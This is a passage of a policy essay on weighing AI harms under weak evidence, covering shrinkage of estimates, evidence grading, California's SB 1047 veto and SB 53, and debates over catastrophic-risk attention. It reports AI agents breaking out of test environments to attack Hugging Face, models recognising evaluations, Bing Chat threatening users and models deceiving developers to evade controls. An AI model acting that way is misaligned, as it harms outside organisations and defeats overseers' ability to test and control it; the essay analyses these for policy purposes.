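|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 0.98 | 18,700 | 19,800 |
| B | 50,000 | 0.67 | 13,800 | 33,000 |
| C | 80 million | 0.20 | 9,600 | 79,700 |

The medians are in the reverse of the original order. C was 4,000 times as large as A and is now about half as large. But converting the corrected value back from the log scale gives only the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below. Expected harm requires the mean, and ranking by the mean puts C first again and A last.

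C's mean is much higher than its median because a lot of uncertainty remains after shrinkage. There is a 90% chance that the true figure for C is between about 320 and 280,000 deaths. It can be at most 9,600 below the median, but it could be hundreds of thousands above it. The worst 5% of possibilities contribute about two-thirds of C's mean. A's median and mean are nearly the same because little uncertainty remains in its estimate.

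On these assumptions, there is about a 63% chance that A is the larger harm, but C causes more deaths in expectation. Someone who accepts the rule of expected harm should use the mean and put C first. The median suits someone who wants to be right about which harm is larger, but that is an odd aim for a funder if mistakes in one direction lead to far more deaths. Shrinkage narrows the gap from a factor of 4,000 to a factor of four, so a modest difference in what the remedies achieve could now determine where the money should go.

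### How much depends on the prior

The order of the means is also fragile. Changing only the prior gives these results.

| Deaths from a typical harm | Prior spread | Mean for A | Mean for B | Mean for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 19,800 | 33,000 | 79,700 |
| 100 | 1 | 18,900 | 15,500 | 12,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20,900 | 70,400 | 503,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 16,500 | 5,800 | 3,600 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 20,600 | 72,200 | 2.6 million |

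The figure for A hardly moves, because there is good evidence about it. The figure for C varies by a factor of more than 700, and C can rank first or last. In the original case, a harm with no evidence would have a mean of about 14,200, only because the prior allows that it might be large. The argument for C raises that mean to 79,700, but a reasonable change of prior would make a bigger difference.

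There is no agreed way to choose this prior. It could be based on recorded AI harms, new technologies in general or past predictions of human extinction, and each would give a different answer. A prior mean of 3 with a spread of 1 implies that only one harm in two million is as large as the estimate for C, which seems too confident. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people. One such pandemic per century would mean several million expected deaths per decade, and under the same prior, a harm that large has a probability of roughly one in 10,000. This supports Ord's objection about the shape of the curve. A prior that gives more probability to extreme cases would shrink the estimate for C much less.

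The spread is as much of a problem as the average. In a comment on the GiveWell post, David Barry took a charity programme that seemed to save a life for $100 and assumed it was among the best 5%. On that assumption, a typical charity of this kind spends about $4,500 per life saved if nearly all of them fall within a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, but $260 if the range is only tenfold.

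People can estimate a prior from data when there are many similar cases with known results. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. This can't be done for C, because there is no collection of extinction risks with known outcomes. As titotal also points out, the weight depends on the ratio of the error to the spread of true values, so a speculative estimate does not deserve a heavy discount if speculative cases vary more. Loss of control, for example, might turn out to be harmless or to kill everyone. If the prior spread for C is 2, its weight rises to 0.5 and its mean to about 57 million.

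It is also a mistake to discount the same weakness twice. C's 1% probability needs shrinking if it came straight from a model, but not if it is the considered credence of someone who has already allowed for flaws in the argument and for how rarely such predictions come true. GiveWell, for example, multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to one experiment, and titotal warns against also applying a full correction for the optimiser's curse.

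Independent evidence reduces the need for shrinkage. If a second estimate of C agreed with the first and had an unrelated error of the same size, the combined error would fall from 2 to 1.4. C's median would then be about 43,000, so C would come first on both measures. However, a survey of experts who have all read the same argument for loss of control is not independent of that argument. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post and commented that he meant it to show why rough estimates mislead. He thought it was much harder to use for an exact calculation. The tables above also seem better suited to showing why rough estimates mislead than to exact calculation.

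### Why risks that resist analysis stay worrying

Weak evidence changes people's views little, so it can also keep a risk near the top of a list if they were already worried about it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel makes this argument in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. He notes that people who study existential risk tend to worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse, and less about climate change, for which there are tested models and evidence about past changes in temperature.

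Suppose someone hears about several possible catastrophes and gives each a 10% chance of being a major threat. If research could settle every case, about nine in ten would turn out not to be major threats. Research does settle the easy cases and rules out most of them, while the hard ones stay at 10%. The person ends up most worried about the hard ones without having made a mistake. Garfinkel gives the example of overpopulation, which many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s thought might soon threaten humanity. He thinks a 10% credence may have been reasonable for someone hearing about it then, although overpopulation did not turn out to be a major risk.

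Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being a machine that always pays and a 90% chance of being one that never pays, and the player cannot see the payouts. One has a model number, so the player can phone the manufacturer and will most likely learn that it never pays. The other has no markings, so its chance stays at 10%. The player should keep playing the unmarked machine, even though it probably never pays.

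In the same way, loss of control might rank high largely because it is hard to study. Garfinkel thinks it can still be right to concentrate on it. Better information will probably show that the worry was excessive, but people today cannot rule out the smaller chance that it would make them far more worried.

One commenter objected that 10% is too high a starting point. The commenter thought that about 99% of the ideas that first seem like possible threats to humanity would later look implausible, with a remaining risk of about 1% each. Even if the other 1% were certain to kill everyone, the average risk would be 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2%. Another commenter replied that small changes to the assumptions bring the figure back to 10%. For instance, if one in ten of the threats were certain to kill everyone, the starting credence should be at least 10%.

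Elsewhere in the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that most such ideas, including a collapse of honeybees, deserve less than 1%, and that he meant 10% only for the few most plausible threats. That is a fair answer, but people would still have to agree on which threats are plausible enough, which is much of what they disagreed about. The objector allowed that continued worry among people who have studied a danger could justify a 10% credence. Garfinkel's point about the order also holds with a lower starting credence, since an unresolved 2% is still higher than a 0.1% that research has settled. But a credence of 2% instead of 10% would justify much less spending.

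Garfinkel also suggests that this explains why estimates of AI risk vary so much. Some people start near 50% and want evidence that things will go well, while others, including him, start low and want evidence that things will go badly. Neither side has much evidence to persuade the other.

### Reporting confidence separately from probability

Since people disagree about priors, a scientific panel may prefer to report how good the evidence is and let readers decide how much to discount it. Medicine and climate science both have established ways to do this.

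Many panels that write medical guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the evidence for each effect of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. A panel lowers the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent or imprecise, if studies with unwelcome results seem to be missing, or if the evidence is indirect, meaning it concerns different patients, treatments or outcomes from those that matter. It can raise the rating for reasons such as a very large effect.

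The trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work shows how this would apply to AI. Evidence from a randomised trial starts with a high rating. A panel would probably lower the rating for indirectness, because the tasks only stood in for a dangerous procedure and the models were those of mid-2025. It would lower the rating again for imprecision, because the range of plausible effects was so wide. The evidence would then be rated low or very low, even though it came from one of the best experiments on the subject.

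The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far experts agree. *Likelihood* is a probability in words, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". IPCC authors normally use likelihood terms only for findings in which they have high confidence.

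Rating confidence separately from likelihood makes it harder to mistake uncertainty for low likelihood. In its 2021 report, the IPCC had low confidence in projections that sea level could rise by nearly two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It reported the possibility anyway because scientists understand ice sheets too poorly to rule it out.

### What an AI version would look like

Neither of the main international assessments of AI has made much use of such a scale. The executive summary of the United Nations report has no confidence grades. It warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but readers cannot tell whether "may" means a 1% chance, a 40% chance or that the panel was unwilling to give a number. The panel also describes the whole report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse on every point, so it is unclear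 how much members agreed on that warning. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report will inform a second global dialogue in May 2027, so the panel has an obvious opportunity to add grades.

Bengio and colleagues come closer in the *International AI Safety Report* by identifying which harms have robust empirical evidence. But they do this in ordinary prose, so readers cannot compare individual findings as they can in an IPCC report.

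A graded version would have to apply to specific claims, because evidence about the same harm can be strong on one point and weak on another. The grades below are only illustrative.

| Claim | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use cloned voices to steal money | Very high | Many documented cases |
| AI-related fraud costs Americans $6.3 billion a year | Low | The figure appears to be scaled up from reported losses |
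| AI agents have broken into real organisations' systems during tests | Very high | Several investigated incidents |
| AI makes a novice much more likely to succeed in building a biological weapon | Low | Indirect tests and one small trial |
| The chance of permanently losing control of AI within ten years is about 1% | Very low | No instances, no trend and deep disagreement |

Theory-based harms would fall at or near the bottom of the confidence scale almost by definition. "Very low" in the last row would mean that the true probability could be far below or far above 1%. A panel could give more information by grading each premise of the argument. It might have high confidence that agents sometimes pursue goals their developers did not intend, and very low confidence that people would fail to regain control. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should reserve low-confidence findings for subjects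 of major concern and explain why they include them. This approach would suit loss of control well.

A large sample does not guarantee a high grade, because the estimate can still depend on how the harm is defined. In a study of an AI model that ranks CVs, Wilson and colleagues counted a result as discriminatory when one group's selection rate was less than 80% of another's. By that definition, 55% of the cases comparing white and Black men were discriminatory, and random variation could change that figure by only a point or two. With another common threshold, about 67%, the figure fell to 21%. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" to standardise how evaluators report such results. A grade for this kind of harm would need to cover the choice of definition as well as the data.

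### Well-studied harms and serious harms

The main objection to evidence grades is that they measure how well people have studied a harm, and a poorly studied harm can be worse than a well-studied one. If a funder ranked A, B and C by grade, A would come first even if C were hard to study but almost certain to happen. The ranking could also perpetuate itself, because money would go to harms researchers already understand.

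Giving less weight to weakly supported estimates affects present harms as well as feared disasters. The United Nations panel notes that evidence about AI's impacts comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. It also reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of use, such as scams through mobile-money services in East Africa. Some harms may therefore be worse where the evidence is thinner. Ranking harms by the grade of their evidence would put fraud against Americans, who can file a complaint with the FBI, above similar fraud against people whose losses nobody records.

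Inconsistent results can also lower a grade even when the studies are sound. The panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark. Both findings could be right, because the two countries' labour markets work differently. A single low grade for "AI reduces employment" would hide the fact that the effect could differ by country.

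Under GRADE, panels rate the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, which partly answers the objection. A medical panel can strongly recommend a treatment on low-quality evidence if it does little harm and patients are likely to die without it. A panel on AI risks could likewise give its lowest grade to an estimate of the chance of losing control, and still strongly recommend that companies check whether their test computers can access the internet.

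## Requiring evidence before acting, and acting to obtain it

Medical panels sometimes strongly recommend a treatment based on weak evidence, but many legislators think a binding rule on AI needs more support. If the evidence for a harm falls below their minimum standard, they adopt no binding measure against it, whatever its estimated size.

Suppose a government regulates only harms with documented victims. In the invented example, it would regulate Harm A but not Harm B (a 5% chance of a million deaths) or Harm C (a 1% chance of extinction). Shrinkage would still give C some weight, and Price's threshold falls as the possible harm grows, but this rule requires documented victims however large the possible harm is. Even if new research raised the probability of C from 1% to 20%, the government would not act, because C would still have no documented victims.

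Governments have good reasons to require some evidence before acting. Binding rules take money or freedom from people and are hard to repeal, so a government owes those people a justification they can check. Requiring evidence also stops anyone from winning an argument just by imagining a bigger catastrophe. The difficulty is deciding how much evidence to require.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to write protocols to prevent catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, and be able to turn off the models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models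 caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

An industry coalition proposed the highest threshold for evidence. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had misused a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) to cause mass casualties. That was true, but under this standard California could regulate the danger only after a mass-casualty attack.

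In August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties, but "ample evidence" of harms such as discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also made a separate and better objection, that developers had no standard tests to confirm whether a model could cause critical harm, yet the bill tied liability to guidance that nobody had written. This objection concerns the evidence for the remedy, so it could be right even if the danger were certain.

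Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, in a message that set a lower threshold for evidence than the industry letter had. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. That standard would presumably admit harms extrapolated from trends. Much of his criticism concerned the bill's scope, which was based on models' cost and size and so might miss dangerous small models while burdening harmless uses of large ones. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence and said the companies acknowledged that the risks were real and growing rapidly.

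### What counts as evidence

Newsom also asked three senior academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The resulting report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), argues against requiring observed harm before acting. Its example is that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. This is a good argument for the general principle, but physicists make that prediction from a well-tested theory, and no theory of AI is nearly as reliable. More usefully, the report accepts other kinds of evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies.

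Evidence of that kind had grown quickly since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for help with serious cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues cite both, along with growing evidence that models can detect when someone is testing them. All of this should count for a lot under Newsom's standard, but none of it would count under the coalition's, because nobody had died.

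In July 2025 a group of 20 scholars, several of whom had worked on the California report, published a paper on evidence and AI policy in *Science*. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, explained it in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). The paper adopts a classification of risks from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

| Causing harm today | Partial evidence, possibly growing |
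|---|---|
| Scams | Large-scale effects on the labour market |
| Non-consensual intimate images | AI-enabled hacking |
| Child sexual abuse material | AI-enabled biological attacks |
| Unreliable output | Loss of control |
| Bias | |
| Privacy violations | |

The columns reflect what people knew at the time and don't measure how bad each harm could be. AI-enabled hacking now belongs at least partly in the left column, since there are well over a hundred confirmed cases. The *Science* paper treats experts' disagreement about the risks in the right column as a reason to produce evidence faster, not as a reason for governments to ignore those risks.

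### Marginal risk as a test

The *Science* paper and the California report both advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, or what AI adds to existing dangers. In the laboratory trial with novices, for example, the AI group's success rate is little use for judging marginal risk unless it is compared with the internet group's. Thinking about marginal risk can also help policymakers find a better remedy. If terrorists could already find dangerous instructions elsewhere, checks on who buys biological materials would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

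A much more demanding test requires proof of marginal risk before any new rule. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Even voice-clone fraud might fail that test, because the FBI's count does not measure marginal risk.

The answer also depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose each of ten new models makes attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it. Each developer could say that its model added little, yet attackers would end up about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Comparing the latest model with the world before such models existed would show the whole increase. For loss of control, this comparison is easy because the risk is zero without advanced AI. All of it is therefore marginal risk, but knowing this does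 not help estimate its size.

### Biased evidence and deliberate delay

In an earlier version of their argument, published in 2024, Bommasani and 16 co-authors held that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such a standard systematically neglects some harms, because the available evidence is not a fair sample.

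Part of the bias comes from what companies disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler biases in how it describes people persist. A harm without precedent leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

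Their other main argument is that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies demanded more proof to delay regulation long after there was good reason to act. Casper and colleagues print three passages and invite readers to guess which is which: one from a letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom, one from a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, and one from a 1990 argument against climate action. The resemblance is striking, but it does not show that the members of Congress were wrong, because people with honest doubts also ask for evidence and some alarms are false.

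The history is more persuasive as an argument about who controls the evidence. The California report describes how the tobacco industry suppressed independent research, and how energy companies had recorded the risks of climate change in their own documents. If a company can avoid regulation while the public lacks proof, it has a reason not to look for proof, or not to publish it. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 2024 article's authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta, that future AI rules might affect. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties do not refute the article.

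A demand for proof can also block action on present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who called policy against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" and said there had not been "massive evidence" of such discrimination. Lofgren had named discrimination as one of the harms with ample evidence. They could reach opposite conclusions partly because neither said how much evidence would be enough, and a rejected job applicant would struggle to meet either standard.

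### Light rules and heavy rules

Casper and colleagues' most useful proposal is to require less proof for less burdensome rules. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because many of these rules produce the missing evidence.

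They list 15 aims for rules of this kind, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. They consider the burden of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks. That is fair for registering a model, but it understates the burden of an independent assessment, which requires skilled evaluators and access to a company's systems. An assessment is still far less burdensome than a ban.

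SB 1047 combined both kinds of rule. Lofgren objected to its liability and shutdown provisions but supported its protection for whistleblowers. Applying a separate standard of evidence to each provision would probably have narrowed the dispute more than arguing about whether the harms were "hypothetical".

The 2025 *Science* paper takes up part of this criticism. It warns that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, as with tobacco and fossil fuels, and it lists its authors' ties to companies. It also recommends several measures from Casper and colleagues' list, such as more disclosure by developers, outside testing before release and monitoring afterwards. It adds a recommendation for legal protection for independent researchers, who may break a developer's terms of service by testing its safeguards. But it does not say how much evidence a ban or a liability rule would need,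 which was much of the disagreement.

### What a study is worth

A simple calculation shows when to look for evidence before acting. Suppose a possible harm has a 10% chance of being real and would cost society 1,000 units if it is. A measure that costs 150 units would prevent it completely. A perfect study would reveal whether the harm is real in time to use the measure.

| Choice | Cost if the harm is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
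|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Never act | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Study first, then act only if the harm is real | 150 | 0 | 15 |

Without a study, not acting has the lower expected cost, so a sceptical legislator is right to vote against the measure. But the legislator should also be willing to pay up to 85 for the study, because it reduces the expected cost from 100 to 15. This reduction is called the *value of information*.

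The legislator's gate gives the right answer here only because the harm is fairly small. If the harm were 10,000, the expected loss from never acting would be 1,000, while the loss from acting now would still be 150. A fixed gate would reject the measure in both cases.

Real studies can be wrong. Suppose this study detects a real harm 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no harm. The expected cost, including missed harms and unnecessary measures, is then 45.5, so the study is worth 54.5. If it detects only half of real harms, perhaps because the model recognises the test and behaves well, its value falls to 29.

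A study that finishes after any real harm has already happened is worth nothing for this decision, and the expected cost is again 100, plus the cost of the study. If there is a 50% chance that a real harm would arrive before the result, the expected cost of waiting is 57.5 and a perfect study is worth 42.5. A temporary precaution that costs 30 and holds off the harm until the result is in would reduce the expected total from 57.5 to 45.

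A late result matters more when the harm is larger. With a harm of 10,000 and the same 50% chance of a late result, waiting has an expected loss of 507.5, compared with 150 for acting at once. So it can be right to act first and study afterwards, if people can still lift the measure when the study finds no danger. This example illustrates the evidence dilemma and shows why the same delay could be acceptable for fraud but reckless for irreversible loss of control. However, nobody knows how likely it is that a study of loss of control would come too late.

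### If-then rules

A study also has no value if its result would not change what anyone does. The *Science* paper therefore recommends *if-then* rules, which state in advance what governments or companies will do if particular evidence appears. Governments already use such rules in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. With these rules, people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on how to respond. For instance, a government might require extra safeguards if a trial shows that a model at least doubles a novice's chance of completing dangerous laboratory work. A sceptic who thinks no trial will ever show this gives up little by agreeing to the rule.

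It is hard to write a trigger that works. In the trial with novices, for example, the range of plausible effects was too wide to confirm a doubling or rule one out. An if-then rule has to specify what happens after an inconclusive result, and that decision determines who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic took on the burden in 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Another approach is Google's early warning level, which a model reaches before the level the company considers critical, leaving time to prepare.

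For loss of control, a trigger has to be an event that happens well before control is lost for good. Agents breaking out of a test environment and attacking a real company would have been a sensible choice. If legislators had agreed on that trigger in 2024, they could have debated what should follow more calmly, before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 activated it.

### SB 53 and its first test

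Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which is mostly meant to produce evidence. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the million deaths in the Delphi study.

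The law includes a version of the marginal-risk test that excludes risk from information publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answers, which avoids the problem of ten small increases.

SB 53 also requires large developers to describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards in response. This resembles an if-then rule, but each company chooses both the thresholds and the safeguards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill prescribes no particular standards. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had already dropped independent audits from the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Americans for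 Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own frameworks and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The most damaging change was to incident reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. One category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, even if nobody is injured. But the deception must demonstrate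 a materially greater catastrophic risk, and behaviour in evaluations designed to elicit such deception is excluded.

A law meant to supply early evidence therefore had a reporting threshold that excluded one of the most informative incidents so far. Near misses are especially valuable because they let people learn before anyone is hurt. Reporting them also takes little effort, so there is little reason to require proof of injury first. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law.

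The attack does not show that SB 1047 would have prevented it, but it weakens the claim that such dangers are entirely theoretical. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes once-hypothetical risks as now serious, documented concerns. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so the reporting gap could spread unless other states define incidents more broadly. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year and recommend whether to change which models and developers the law covers, but it is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

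## Whether treating present and catastrophic harms together distorts policy and research

California handles AI harms in separate laws, with SB 53 for catastrophic risk and other statutes for deepfakes. Scientific panels and expert surveys more often put all the harms on one list, as the Delphi study did with its 24 risks. Some critics of including catastrophic risks on such lists make the *distraction claim*, which is that attention to catastrophic AI risk takes attention or resources from present harms. This claim is about how people and institutions behave, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the danger of extinction is real.

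### Four separate complaints

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, in a post with over 37 million views. The publicity revived a 2023 argument in which critics often make several complaints at once.

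The simplest complaint is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. For *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Mollick thinks people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but fears that they will be unable to talk about anything else, including how to steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticises was harsher, and called stories about existential risk "not constructive". The science writer Philip Ball (2026) makes the complaint in his title, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

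Critics also complain that talk of catastrophe lets companies steer regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the *Nature* editorial as arguing that doomsday stories feed a race between countries, attract investment, weaken calls for regulation and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Marcus (2026) similarly argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists respond to each warning with more money. Ball writes in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has been allowed "to set the terms of debate".

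Marcus and Ball's complaint is about who benefits from the warnings, and it doesn't depend on the warnings being dishonest. Marcus accepts that at least some of the companies believe them, and Ball suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth. Evidence that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere therefore doesn't answer the complaint.

Critics also object that a single list makes speculation look like recorded fact. Marcus makes this point about Coxon, who had worked at two leading companies and could report what colleagues believed, but had no special knowledge of how a machine might exterminate humanity. Marcus thinks the media too rarely distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge. Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where the estimates came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, but a news story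 can easily present it as a measurement.

Critics on the other side complain that a long list of ordinary harms weakens action on the worst ones. The British government used this reasoning in 2025 when it told its AI institute to stop focusing on bias so that the institute could concentrate on "the most serious risks".

The complaints about distraction and dilution both assume that total resources are fixed, although they seem like opposites. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, with 80 working on weapons and loss of control and 20 on bias. If its budget is fixed, moving ten people to either team takes ten from the other, and both complaints are right. If alarm about weapons persuades ministers to pay for 40 more staff, both teams can grow. Much of the dispute is therefore about the empirical question of whether the total is fixed.

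### What frightening headlines do to readers

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

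The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

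The main effects of reading the existential headlines are listed below. The adjusted p-value is the probability, corrected for the number of tests, of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
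| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible. Five of the six estimates for immediate harm also went up, although only one rise was statistically clear. If the headlines had distracted readers from immediate harm, ratings of it should have fallen.

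The exception is May's fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in June with a larger sample and found a small rise. Judging by the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. This is good evidence against an effect as large as May's, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

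Participants were also already more worried about present harms. In June they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely. Yet they gave both kinds about the same score for impact, which is surprising given that existential harms include human extinction. The scale stopped at 10, so, like the Delphi study's top category, it could not distinguish extinction from a much smaller disaster.

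These experiments can't establish how institutions behave. Ministers have limited time and must choose which bills to work on, but the main ratings let participants give both kinds of harm a 10, so they couldn't detect distraction that comes from having to choose. The treatment was also small. By 2024 most participants had probably already seen a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

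A survey by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public engagement with AI risks, did make people choose between messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four random messages each time.

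Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the abstract, existential risk was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also a small sample for any theme. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the overall score for mental health.

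Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google search trends. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a statement about it, but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Search data is a crude measure of concern, but it suggests that a documented death raised public interest in regulating AI more than several years of warnings about extinction did.

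Catastrophe does not seem to have dominated news coverage before 2025 either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed reporting in 27 countries, none of them in Latin America, and sorted it into six kinds of risk. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related, cognitive and content-safety risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. The balance may have changed in autumn 2026, when Coxon's resignation was heavily covered and Mollick made his complaint.

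This evidence makes it unlikely that warnings about extinction have made the public indifferent to present harms. It applies less to ministers, officials and funders, who read different things and have fixed budgets.

### Which subjects institutions dropped

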